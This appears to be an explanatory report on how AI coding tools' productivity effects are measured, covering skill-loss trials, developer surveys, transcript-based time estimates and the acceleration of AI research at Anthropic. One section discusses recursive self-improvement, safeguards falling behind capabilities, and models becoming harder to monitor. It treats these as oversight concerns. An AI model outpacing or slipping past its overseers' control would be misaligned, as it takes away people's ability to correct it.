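The time result also depended on the design of the exercise. In a pilot with 20 people, the AI group was significantly faster, partly because people without AI struggled with ordinary Python syntax. Shen and Tamkin wanted to study how people learned Trio, so they then added syntax hints. The hints suited that purpose, but they also removed some of the work on which AI had been saving time.

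On the quiz, the AI group averaged 50% and the group without AI averaged 67%, a gap of about 0.74 standard deviations (p = 0.01). (Shen and Tamkin also give the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which would be 15 percentage points instead of 17.) With so few people, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations. The gap was largest on debugging questions, perhaps because people without AI ran into more errors and had to solve them on their own.

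Scores also varied with how people used AI. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 people from the AI group into six styles.

| How participants used AI | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only conceptual questions | 7 | 22 | 65% |
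| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had AI write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Relied on AI to debug or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged 69%, about the same as the group without AI, while the other 12 averaged 33%. Asking for explanations may protect learning, but participants chose their own style, and those who asked conceptual questions may instead have been more interested in Trio or quicker to understand it. The groups are also very small, and Anthropic does not claim that the styles caused the differences.

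The trial measured how well people learned a new skill, not whether they lost an old one. They took the quiz straight after the task, so the gap could shrink or grow over the following months. The trial also used a chatbot rather than an agent. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning more, because people spend less time thinking about what to ask, but they did not test this.

Other evidence on skill is weaker. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) found a difference in practice style between cohorts that is consistent with AI-assisted practice. Its data cannot establish that AI caused the difference, so it relies on Shen and Tamkin's trial for causal evidence. In a survey for *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), 64% of respondents named skill degradation as a risk of AI, but the survey did not measure skill.

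Shen and Tamkin also found it hard to keep people from using AI in their early pilots. In the first pilot, 35% of the no-AI group used it anyway, and in the second, about 25% did despite explicit warnings. The researchers then moved to another recruitment platform, where they could check screen recordings. Without such checks, they would probably have found a smaller gap between learning with and without AI.

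### When working without AI becomes slower

A decline in unaided skill can make a tool look better even if it hasn't improved. Suppose a developer takes 60 minutes to do a task with AI and 80 without it. A year later, the task still takes 60 minutes with AI, but the developer is out of practice and would need 100 without it.

| | First year | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes with AI | 60 | 60 |
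| Minutes without AI | 80 | 100 |
| Time saving | 25% | 40% |
| Uplift in time | +33% | +67% |
| Tasks finished in 40 hours with AI | 40 | 40 |
| Tasks finished in 40 hours without AI | 30 | 24 |

Measured uplift has doubled, but the developer finishes no more work than before. The 67% still correctly measures how much faster this developer is today with AI than without it, which an employer thinking of canceling its licenses would want to know. But it doesn't show how much the developer has gained from adopting AI.

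Measuring the effect of adopting AI requires knowing how long the task would take if the developer had never adopted it. If the task takes 60 minutes with AI and would still take 80 minutes for a developer who had never adopted it, AI saves 20 minutes, or 25%. But another year of working by hand might have cut the 80 minutes to 70, in which case AI saves only 10 minutes, or 14%. A switching trial cannot measure how long the task would take without prior AI use, because every participant has already used AI.

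*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a logic-puzzle experiment that randomly varied how much it cost participants to ask an AI for help. Between the first and last phases, the average score without AI rose by 1.95 points for people who never had AI, 1.66 for those with expensive AI and 1.32 for those with cheap AI. All three groups improved on average, so a before-and-after test alone would have found no loss of skill, but comparison with the group that never had AI suggests that people with cheap AI learned about a third less. The evidence is weak, since the difference between these two groups could be chance (p just under 0.10 in a one-sided test).

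Skill can also matter when AI does much of the work, because someone has to review the code and find its errors. If the developer's time with AI also rose, from 60 minutes to 75, measured uplift would stay at 33% (100 / 75) even though output with AI had fallen from 40 tasks to 32. In general,

growth in the uplift factor = growth factor of time without AI / growth factor of time with AI.

Here both times grew by a factor of 1.25, so the ratio between them did not change. If a study reports both times, and not just the ratio, readers can see which one has changed.

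Developers can also take longer on tasks without AI even if they haven't lost any skill. One developer told METR that "my head's going to explode" if they did too much work the old way. Developers who dislike working without AI may work slowly or take more breaks, which affects measured uplift in the same way as a loss of skill. This slowdown might disappear after a few weeks without AI, whereas lost knowledge could take longer to rebuild.

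### Asking the same developers twice

Following the same people over time can show changes that a single survey would miss. For *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, Annie Vella and Kelly Blincoe surveyed professional software engineers who used AI, first in October 2024 and again in April 2025. Of the 158 eligible participants in the first survey, 95 also completed the second.

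In both surveys, 84% of respondents said AI had improved their productivity. Among the 95 who answered twice, 77% gave the same rating, 14% gave a lower one and 9% a higher one. Their experience of the work changed more, with the share who said AI had worsened their concentration, mental effort or speed of feedback rising from 14% to 27%. Nobody who started in this group moved to a positive rating on all three, which could be seen only by surveying the same people twice.

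The averages also did not show how individuals' time spent reviewing code changed. The average rating rose only slightly, but 40% of participants moved towards more time and 23% towards less. Observing the same people repeatedly can identify who changed, though some of the movement is probably noise in how they answered a single question.

Including the 40% who dropped out could change the results considerably. Among the 95 who stayed, 13 lowered their productivity rating. The share for the full group would be 8% if none of the 63 dropouts had lowered theirs, and 48% if all of them had. Dropouts had similar jobs and experience to those who stayed, but people who had become disillusioned with AI may have been less willing to answer another survey about it. The study also excluded people who had already given up on AI.

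The effect of AI may have changed even though productivity ratings stayed steady. Over the six months, 82% of the matched participants changed their combination of tools, and models improved. Better tools may have raised both productivity and expectations, leaving the ratings unchanged. Vella and Blincoe acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of new tools, better models and growing familiarity. They also didn't record how long each person had used AI before the first survey, so their results don't show how productivity changes with experience.

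The survey did not measure how well participants worked without AI, so it cannot show whether that skill declined. In April 2025, people whose main concern was becoming dependent on AI reported the largest productivity gains. Perhaps they came to rely on AI because it helped them most. Their gains may also have seemed larger because they had become slower without it.

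## Surveys and transcripts: estimating the work that was not done by hand

Many of the largest claims for AI coding tools come from asking developers how much time they save. Developers must compare the time a task took with AI to the time it would have taken by hand, which nobody measured. Some researchers now have an AI model estimate that unmeasured time from a record of the work. Neither method requires developers to work without AI, which was the main obstacle in METR's second trial, but both rely on a guess instead of a measured time.

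### Why people misjudge the time they save

Experiments on short everyday tasks suggest that the time by hand is not the harder part to estimate, even though the developer has to imagine it. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used 24 simple tasks, such as naming Olympic medalists or summarizing a text. One group predicted how long the tasks would take, and another did them, either alone or with a chatbot.

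| | Predicted seconds | Actual seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 99 | 94 |
| Working with AI | 43 | 86 |
| Time saved by AI | 56 | 7.5 |

People predicted their unaided time well but expected tasks with AI to take half as long as they did. The measured saving of 7.5 seconds was not statistically significant. The forecasts were for non-programming tasks that take a few minutes, so the size of the error may not apply to developers. But METR's early-2025 trial found that experienced programmers were also too optimistic about AI's effect on their speed, even after they had done the work.

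Using AI did not correct the error. In another experiment, people who had just done two tasks with AI were more likely than people who had started by working alone to believe AI would be faster on the next tasks, which were easy ones where it saved no time on average. They also chose AI for 44.5% of those tasks, compared with 27.7% for the people who had started alone.

People may judge time partly by effort. In a related experiment, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026, *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*) found that AI made tasks feel less demanding even when it did not make them faster. This could explain the error in time estimates, but the experiment did not test whether lower effort caused it.

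Waiting may have a similar effect because it doesn't feel like working. It can't explain the error in that experiment, where the chatbot answered in about three seconds. But a coding agent may run for minutes or hours, and a developer who reads the news in the meantime may not count that time as part of the task.

Memory could add to the problem, although these experiments did not test it. If AI cuts a five-hour task to 30 minutes but adds 6 minutes to each of nine one-hour tasks, it saves 26% of the total time. A developer who mainly remembers the five-hour task might report being ten times as fast.

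Developers' satisfaction with a tool is also a poor guide to how much time it saves. In the survey for *Beyond the Commit*, 86% of developers at the bank BNY Mellon were satisfied with GitHub Copilot, but around 60% said it saved them less than an hour a week. The correlation between the two answers was only 0.34. Over 100 developers reported saving at least two hours a week but were neutral or dissatisfied.

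Even an accurate answer about speed can overstate the benefit, because people tend to answer for the tasks they do now. METR gives the example of someone who spends a tenth of the week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. The week's work would have taken 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 times as long without AI, even if the website is worth very little.

Finally, developers choose whether to answer a survey, which can bias the result even if everyone who responds tells the truth. Suppose 1 in 10 developers is an enthusiast whose work is worth 4 times as much with AI, while everyone else's is worth 1.5 times as much. The true average is 1.75. If 10% of the enthusiasts respond but only 1.1% of the others do, enthusiasts make up about half of the sample and the average answer is about 2.75.

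### METR's survey of 349 technical workers

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 people in technical jobs. Academics and PhD students were the largest group (129), followed by software engineers (87), researchers (71) and founders or managers (48). METR found them through GitHub, university and conference directories, X and its staff's professional networks. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, though the rate was much higher among METR's staff and their contacts. METR paid about 70% of participants an average of $200 each. With such a low response rate, the kind of selection in the example above could easily have affected the results.

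One question asked how much longer participants' tasks would have taken without AI. Three others asked about value. The Financial Times' *Are we thinking about AI and productivity all wrong?* gives their wording, which was roughly as follows:

- How many copies of you, without AI, would your team have to hire to replace you?
- How many months would it have taken you, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's?
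- What fraction of the value you deliver now could you produce if AI tools became unavailable?

The median answer was 3x for speed and between 1.4x and 2x for value, depending on the question. METR had expected speed to be higher than value because of task substitution, but was surprised that the gap was not larger.

The second and third questions on value should give matching answers, since someone who would have needed two months should also say they could produce half the value. But the answers differed noticeably, so the wording alone can change the result.

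A Financial Times columnist's answers to the questions show how easily people estimate time saved when asked about value. The columnist estimated that a month's work would have taken an extra week without AI, a gain of about 25%. But only three of those five days were critical to quality, and the other two went on extras that readers might not have missed. By that count, the gain in value is closer to 15%.

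Participants also estimated their gain in value at other dates. The median estimate was 1.3 times for March 2025, 2 times for March 2026 and 2.5 times for March 2027. METR notes that the 2025 figure fits what developers believed in its first trial, but that trial measured a slowdown, so the agreement shows only that different groups held similar beliefs.

The checks on the answers have the same limit, because a person who doubles every estimate would pass them. METR removed 10 of the original 359 participants, mostly because their answers contradicted each other, and found moderate correlations between the value questions.

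METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group it examined. They knew about the earlier gap between belief and measurement, which may have made their estimates more accurate or led them to overcorrect. They may also do different work, or have fewer chances to switch to tasks that suit AI. METR weakly favours the first explanation.

METR then reviewed the seven participants who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more value questions. It could see public results from two and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Two more described agents doing things that METR doubted the agents could do. One seemed to have agents producing an impressive amount of work, though METR thought the gain was in quantity rather than value. The last two gave too little information to judge. Extreme answers are the most likely to be exaggerated, so this review is weak evidence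 about the typical participant. Correcting all seven participants' answers would barely change the medians.

The median participant said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month, and some named more than their entire estimated salary. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because employers, not employees, receive most of the value of the work.

### The case for asking anyway

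METR still recommends surveys because they are cheap, cover many kinds of work and are easy to run inside AI companies. Trials are expensive, and benchmarks tend to cover tasks that are easy to score. In its February 2026 update on its second trial, METR was optimistic that carefully chosen questions could overcome some of the problems with self-reports.

Surveys can also be more useful for trends than for levels. If people always overstate their gains by the same factor, that factor cancels out when researchers compare answers from different years. METR wants to survey the same participants repeatedly, which would avoid relying on their memory of 2025. The exaggeration might not stay constant, though, since Yu and colleagues found that using AI can make beliefs less accurate.

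METR also suggests asking managers or people who study productivity within the company. They may be less attached to a particular developer's tools and better able to judge what the work is worth, but they too have to imagine what would have happened without AI. To measure how much people value the tools, METR proposes asking participants how much money they would accept to go without AI for a month, then removing access for some of them, so that a careless answer could leave a participant worse off.

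### Estimating the missing time from transcripts

Coding agents keep a transcript of each session, with the user's messages, the agent's actions and the resulting code. METR used 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its technical staff, all from January 2026, to estimate how much time the agent had saved. The method has five steps:

1. One AI model, GPT-4o, shortens each transcript by summarizing what the agent did, but keeps the changes to the code.
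2. A second model, GPT-5, acts as a judge and works out which requests succeeded. Rejected and abandoned work counts as zero, as does time spent setting up agents or fixing trivial bugs that the agent introduced.
3. The judge estimates how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would have needed to produce the successful work by hand.
4. To find the time people actually spent, METR divides the day into ten-minute windows and counts those in which the user typed at least one message. A window counts once, even if the user was working with several agents.
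5. The time by hand divided by the time actually spent is the *time savings factor*.

Suppose a developer types messages at 9:03, 9:08 and 9:24, and the judge estimates that the work would have taken two hours by hand. The messages fall into two ten-minute windows, which total 20 minutes, so the factor is 6. If the developer spent the time from 9:10 to 9:20 reading the agent's code, the true time is 30 minutes and the factor should be 4. The method can also overcount time, since a message that took one minute to write counts as ten.

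The estimated factors ranged from about 1.5 to 13, allowing for day-to-day variation in each person's results. To check the judge, METR collected 34 human estimates of how long the work would have taken by hand. Four staff members supplied 26 of these for their own transcripts, and one supplied the other eight from the resulting pull requests and issues. The judge's estimates were typically within a factor of two to three of the human ones, and the correlation between their logarithms was 0.83.

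That correlation shows that the judge can tell long tasks from short ones, but it would be just as high if the judge doubled every estimate. The judge tended to give longer times than the humans. The human figures were also estimates, so the check measures agreement between two sets of estimates. METR separately asked several staff members at the end of a day how much faster Claude Code had made their work. All their answers were below the factor calculated from their transcripts. Since people often overstate the benefit of AI, this is a further reason to think the judge's estimates are too high.

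### Running several agents at once

The staff members who ran more agents in parallel generally had higher time savings factors.

| Staff member | Average main agents running | Hours of use per active day | Time savings factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.32 | 11.3 | 11.6 |
| B | 1.52 | 4.1 | 6.3 |
| C | 1.40 | 3.9 | 5.1 |
| D | 1.17 | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| E | 1.19 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| F | 1.26 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| G | 1.05 | 1.3 | 2.1 |

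Part of this link follows from the method. If one agent does work in ten minutes that would take 30 minutes by hand, the factor is 3. If the developer directs two such agents at once, the work doubles in the same ten minutes and the factor is 6. The saving is real if the developer would otherwise have done both tasks by hand, but smaller if the second task was optional.

Staff member A wrote detailed plans that let agents work alone for one to three hours or more, and often had over ten sessions open. Multiplying A's factor by the hours of use gives about 130 hours of manual work per active day. Over A's 26 active days in January, that is roughly 3,400 hours, more than a year and a half of full-time work. It is hard to believe that A's output that month was worth that much.

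A's most extreme session had a factor of 196. With two messages, A had an agent evaluate 23 software tools against a set of requirements, a task the judge estimated would take 13 hours by hand. Someone without an agent might have evaluated three or four of the tools and picked one.

*The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) also suggests that output rises much less than agent use. It followed 404 engineers at the software company JetBrains for five weeks. When an engineer's agent use, measured by the amount of text the models processed, doubled from one week to another, commits rose by only about 10%. However, commits don't measure all of the benefit. In 89% of technical staff's evaluations of agents, the respondent had used the agent that week for something besides writing code, such as research or planning.

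Heavy parallel use is still unusual outside AI companies. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, found that 29% of Codex users at OpenAI ran at least five agents at once at some point during a week in June 2026. About two thirds of outside users never ran more than one at a time. Results from METR's staff, and from A in particular, may therefore generalize poorly to most developers.

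### Estimates from chats and from merged code

METR adapted its time savings factor from Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), by Alex Tamkin and Peter McCrory. Epoch AI, a research group, later applied METR's approach to the public code of OpenAI's agent, Codex. The three studies differ mainly in how they measure the time people spent with AI.

| | Anthropic | METR | Epoch AI |
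|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 100,000 Claude.ai conversations | 5,305 Claude Code transcripts | 7,524 merged pull requests |
| Time by hand | Claude's estimate | GPT-5's estimate | Median estimate of three AI models |
| Time with AI | Claude's estimate | Ten-minute windows of activity | Not measured |
| Main result | 80% time saving (5 times as fast) | 1.5 to 13 times as fast | 8% of working days contain over 24 hours of manual work |

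The conversations Tamkin and McCrory studied covered many occupations. Claude estimated that the average task would have taken 1.4 hours without AI. It also estimated how long the user had spent, based on the length and complexity of the messages, so neither time was measured. The estimates miss most of what happens after the conversation. If a 90-minute task takes 18 minutes with Claude, the saving is 80%. If the user then spends another 30 minutes correcting the result, the saving falls to 47%.

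Anthropic tested Claude's time estimates on 1,000 software tasks for which developers had recorded their actual time. On a logarithmic scale, Claude's estimates correlated with the actual times at 0.46, and the developers' own estimates at 0.67. Claude saw only each task's title and description, so the test was harder than judging a full conversation. It overestimated short tasks and underestimated long ones. Unlike METR's check, this one used recorded times, but it did not test Claude's estimates of the time users spent with AI.

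Tamkin and McCrory applied the time savings to standard lists of the tasks in each occupation and calculated that current AI could raise US labor productivity growth by 1.8 percentage points a year if everyone adopted it over a decade. METR (2026) objects that each item on such a list covers many different tasks. For example, a developer who used to spend ten hours a week on difficult programming might now spend nine, plus one hour building dashboards with Claude at five times the manual speed. The total time spent on "programming" would be the same, but applying the fivefold speedup to all ten hours would greatly overstate the gain.

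Epoch AI estimated how many hours of manual work the merged code of 41 core Codex contributors represented each day between April 2025 and June 2026. This method doesn't require estimating how long people actually worked. Nobody can do more than 24 hours of manual work in a day, so a day above that limit suggests help from AI. The share of such days rose from 2% in the second quarter of 2025 to 8% a year later.

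The 2% comes from only 101 working days, two of which were over the limit. The second half of 2025 is a firmer starting point, with about 1% of 1,000 days over the limit. The rise since then is too large to be chance, but its size depends on which model judges the work. On a typical pull request, the highest of the three estimates was 2.5 times the lowest, so a day that one model estimates at 24 hours could be 10 hours by another's estimate. An engineer might also work for several days and save all the changes on the last one, which would make that day look superhuman. These errors affect the trend less than the level as long as they don't grow over time, but they could grow if agents write longer code for the same feature.

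Epoch AI also warns that METR's check of its own judge does not apply to Epoch AI's models, because they received the finished code and its description but not the conversations that produced the code.

### From a time savings factor to a productivity gain

METR calls its factors a soft upper bound on how much more productive its staff became, partly because the judge's estimates can be too high. The judge tends to count a task as successful if the user leaves without complaining, and it evaluates each session separately, so it can count work that the user later undid. It also estimates the time a generally experienced engineer would need, while the staff specialize in the work they do and would have been faster.

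Another reason is that some of the work would never have been done by hand. Anthropic's staff said this of 27% of their Claude-assisted work. In METR's check of the judge, one staff member said the same of 3.5 out of 8 pull requests, and those 3.5 made up about 47% of the estimated manual time.

These shares are not directly comparable, because optional tasks may be longer than the rest. If the 27% is a share of tasks, and each of those tasks would take three times as long by hand as each of the others, they would make up 53% of the manual time. Both figures are also rough, because METR's comes from one person and Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* had staff estimate shares of their work in bands of 20 percentage points. The staff also had to imagine what they would have done without AI, which is a problem for estimates of time saved too.

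The correction can still be large. Suppose a developer spends 20 hours with an agent on work that would have taken 100 hours by hand, a factor of 5. If 47 of those 100 hours were for optional work with no value, the developer did useful work that would have taken 53 hours by hand in 20 hours, a factor of 2.65. If the optional work was worth as much as the 9.4 hours spent on it with AI, the factor is (53 + 9.4) / 20, or about 3.1.

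The factor also excludes time spent on other work. METR gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours with Claude Code, at a factor of 4, and four hours in meetings, where AI makes no difference. Without AI, the day's work would have taken 4 × 4 + 4 = 20 hours instead of 8, so the factor for the whole day is 2.5.

This calculation uses the hours the researcher spends on each activity now that AI is available, so 2.5 is the uplift on new tasks. If the researcher also spent four hours coding and four in meetings before AI, the old day's work would now take 1 + 4 = 5 hours, and the uplift on old tasks is 8 / 5, or 1.6 times. The gain in value should lie between the two. If coding and meetings contribute to value in the same way as pull requests and documents in METR's earlier example, the gain is √(16 × 4) / √(4 × 4), or 2 times.

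The overall gain could exceed METR's bound of 4 times because people also use AI outside Claude Code. If the researcher replaced two of the four hours of meetings with other AI-assisted work, that work would have to go more than seven times as fast as by hand to exceed the bound, since 4 × 4 + 2 × 7 + 2 = 32 hours, four times the eight-hour day. METR thinks this is unlikely for the staff it studied.

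## Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research at Anthropic and OpenAI

When the people who build AI use it to work faster, the next models can arrive sooner and speed up the work again. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the end point of this process, *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor. Anthropic says this might increase the risk of people losing control of AI.

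### Why the size of the speedup matters for safety

Capabilities could advance faster than safeguards long before AI can do research without people. If capabilities advance at twice their earlier pace, a safeguard that takes a year to develop has to handle what would earlier have been two years' worth of progress by the time it is ready. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, warns that safety work may not keep pace and that more capable systems can be harder to monitor. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company's chief scientist called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules that same month.

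Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing catastrophic risks, includes a threshold for AI speeding up AI research. The threshold has two conditions, which Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Capabilities must be advancing, or be expected to advance, twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that AI caused the speedup, rather than more computing power or other inputs. Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own view, thinks Anthropic has already met it.

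Underestimating how much AI speeds up research could lead a company to strengthen its safeguards too late. In a public report in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic made this claim less confidently in the private version, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. No available method can distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

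An estimate that is too high can also do harm. A company might hold back a useful model or neglect a more urgent danger, and people might take its next warning less seriously.

In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion, but only because of evidence that appeared after Anthropic made the argument. It thought that Anthropic's staff survey provided little evidence about the risk, and that the argument didn't account for how much AI could accelerate research before automating all of it.

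### From eight times the code to researcher uplift

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day, on average, as in 2021–2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality. Thomas Kwa tried to estimate the gain in a July 2026 METR note, *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*.

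He used a *production function*, a formula that relates the amount of each kind of work to the value of the whole. The simplest version is called Cobb-Douglas:

Y = C^β × N^(1 − β)

Y is the value of a researcher's output, C is the amount of code, and N is the amount of other work, such as planning experiments and discussing results. The *coding share*, β, is the fraction of working time that researchers spent on code before AI. When β is one half, this is the formula METR used for the engineer who writes documents and pull requests.

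Suppose AI doesn't help with the other work, so N stays the same. If code grows by a factor M, value then grows by

U = M^β.

Kwa calls U *researcher uplift*. It is a value uplift that covers a researcher's whole job. If researchers spent half their time coding, U is √8, or about 2.83.

The estimated uplift depends heavily on the share of their time that researchers used to spend coding. Kwa chose one half because it was roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable. A share of 30% would give an uplift of 1.87, and 70% would give 4.29. Uplift reaches 2 only if the share is at least a third.

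Cobb-Douglas also fixes how easily code can replace other work, with an elasticity of substitution, σ, of exactly 1. To relax this, Kwa used a more general function, in which g is the factor by which AI speeds up an hour of coding:

U = [β·g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1)) and M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

Take σ = 2, which makes code a fairly good replacement for other work. With β at one half, the first equation becomes U = (g + 1) / 2 and the second becomes 8 = g² / U. Together they give g ≈ 4.8 and U ≈ 2.91. Other values of σ give similar uplifts:

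| Elasticity of substitution, σ | Implied speedup per hour of coding | Implied share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

In Cunningham's calculations, by contrast, the gain from a fivefold speedup ranged from 8.7% to 400%, depending on whether the sped-up work could replace other work. The results differ because Kwa starts from the amount of code, which already reflects how researchers chose to spend their time. If code is a poor replacement for other work, researchers will have spent less time coding, so only a very large speedup could explain eight times the code. If it is a good replacement, they will have spent more time coding, and a modest speedup is enough. The two effects nearly cancel when M is close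 to e², or 7.39, which is the coincidence in the note's title.

The table also suggests that σ is not very low. Few people would believe that Anthropic's researchers spend only 3.5% of their time on code, or that AI makes coding 114 times as fast. Data on how the researchers divide their time would narrow the range further.

### What a line of code is worth

All these figures assume that a line of code is worth as much as it was before AI. Kwa considers several reasons it might not be.

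AI may speed up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code. When Kwa modeled the two separately, assuming a much smaller speedup for high-stakes code, the estimated uplift fell to between 2.33 and 2.66.

AI may also write more lines of code to do the same thing. Kwa reanalyzed data from ten developers in METR's early-2025 trial who had finished tasks both with and without AI, and found that their code was 1.22 to 2.57 times as long when AI was allowed. Dividing by his rough central estimate of 1.83 would reduce the eightfold rise to about 4.4-fold. The model with two kinds of code then gives an uplift between 1.84 and 2.08. The result also becomes more sensitive to σ, because 4.4 is further from e² than 8 is. With one kind of code, uplift is 2.2 if σ is 0.5 and just under 2 if σ is 2.

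Kwa doubts that longer code explains much of the recent growth. Code per person was 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, when AI already wrote most of it, and rose to 5.8 times and then 8 times the old level in the next two quarters. He does not think newer models write much wordier code. But he concedes that researchers who produce code very quickly may stop reading it, which could make it even longer.

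Some of the new code may do things that hardly matter. Kwa's examples from METR include a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on each other, and redoing all of a project's statistics for a single check. The model accounts for some of this, because each extra line adds less value than the one before. But it assumes that researchers divide their time in whatever way produces the most valuable research. If they write more code because it has become more fun, the model overestimates the value of the extra code.

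Kwa's colleague Nate Rush gives more weight to these problems. He suggests that AI code might be 1.5 times as long and that about half of it might have very little value. That would leave 8 / (1.5 × 2), or about 2.7, times as much useful code, and an uplift of only 1.63.

Even a correct figure for researcher uplift doesn't measure how much research speeds up, because experiments also need computing power, or *compute*. Kwa estimates the research speedup with a rough formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt: (labor speedup)^0.55 × (compute growth)^0.45. The table applies this formula to the Cobb-Douglas case with half of the time spent coding, holding compute fixed to isolate the effect of faster researchers.

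| Average worth of a line compared with before AI | Growth in useful code | Researcher uplift | Speedup in research |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 8 times | 2.83 | 1.77 |
| One half | 4 times | 2.00 | 1.46 |
| One third | 2.7 times | 1.63 | 1.31 |
| One eighth | No growth | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Doubling the speed of research would take a researcher uplift of about 3.5. Kwa thinks the uplift is probably above 2, with 2.5 as a reasonable central estimate, which may be why Anthropic said in April that AI was "well short of" doubling the pace of its progress. The uplift could be higher than the table shows, because AI probably helps with more than code. If it made the other half of the work 1.3 times as fast, the table's 2.83 would become 3.22.

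The eightfold rise is good evidence that Anthropic's researchers work differently now, but it can't show that their uplift is above 2. The estimate falls below 2 if a line of code is now worth slightly less than half what it used to be, and nobody outside the company has measured how much a line is worth.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A more direct approach is to measure how fast a company's models are improving. METR did this at Anthropic between August 12 and October 29, 2026, and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) in November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work. The team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, interviewed around 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

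The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Unreleased models contributed to this result. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that an earlier estimate, made without the latest of these models, was about 1.7 times.

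Other reasonable ways of analyzing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it.

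METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If the index used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 19, AI would account for 7.2 of the 9 extra points, and the index would have risen by 11.8 without them. AI's additional help would then make progress 19 / 11.8, or about 1.6, times as fast. This is fairly close to the 1.77 in Kwa's simplest case, but the agreement could easily be luck. Even if the 80% is exactly right, METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 implies a factor between 1.1 and 2.1.

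Readers cannot check most of the reasoning behind these conclusions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it said that publishing this information could speed up other developers. The evidence might not settle the question even if it were public, since METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

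METR's independence also has limits. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, but that AI companies give it access and free use of their models. METR acknowledges that it could lose access if it criticizes redactions.

### What a company-wide trend can and cannot separate

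Measuring a whole company's progress avoids the task selection that undermined METR's second trial, because nobody has to submit a list of tasks or work without AI. The trend in progress also reflects the benefit of task substitution and the time colleagues spend reviewing AI-written code. An unneeded dashboard adds lines of code but doesn't improve the next model.

The drawback is that the trend combines the effect of AI with everything else that changed at the company. Unlike a randomized trial, it has no control group, which here would be a copy of Anthropic that did the same research without AI. Other developers can't serve as the control group because they use AI too. If their research sped up equally, comparing Anthropic with them would show no effect.

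METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but it thinks factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. Such factors could include new training methods. Epoch AI found that an earlier industry-wide acceleration coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Developers were also using more reinforcement learning and more compute to run their models at the time. A bend in the trend can show when progress sped up, but not which of these changes caused it.

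The result also depends on the baseline. If progress before October 2025 was unusually slow, a return to normal would look like an acceleration. Suppose the index rose by 10 points a year in the baseline period but had earlier sustained a rise of 14 points a year. A current pace of 19 would be 1.9 times the baseline but less than 1.4 times the earlier pace, and Anthropic's threshold refers to the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much. Researchers also had some help from AI during the baseline period, so the 1.9 compares recent progress with progress under earlier tools rather than progress without AI.

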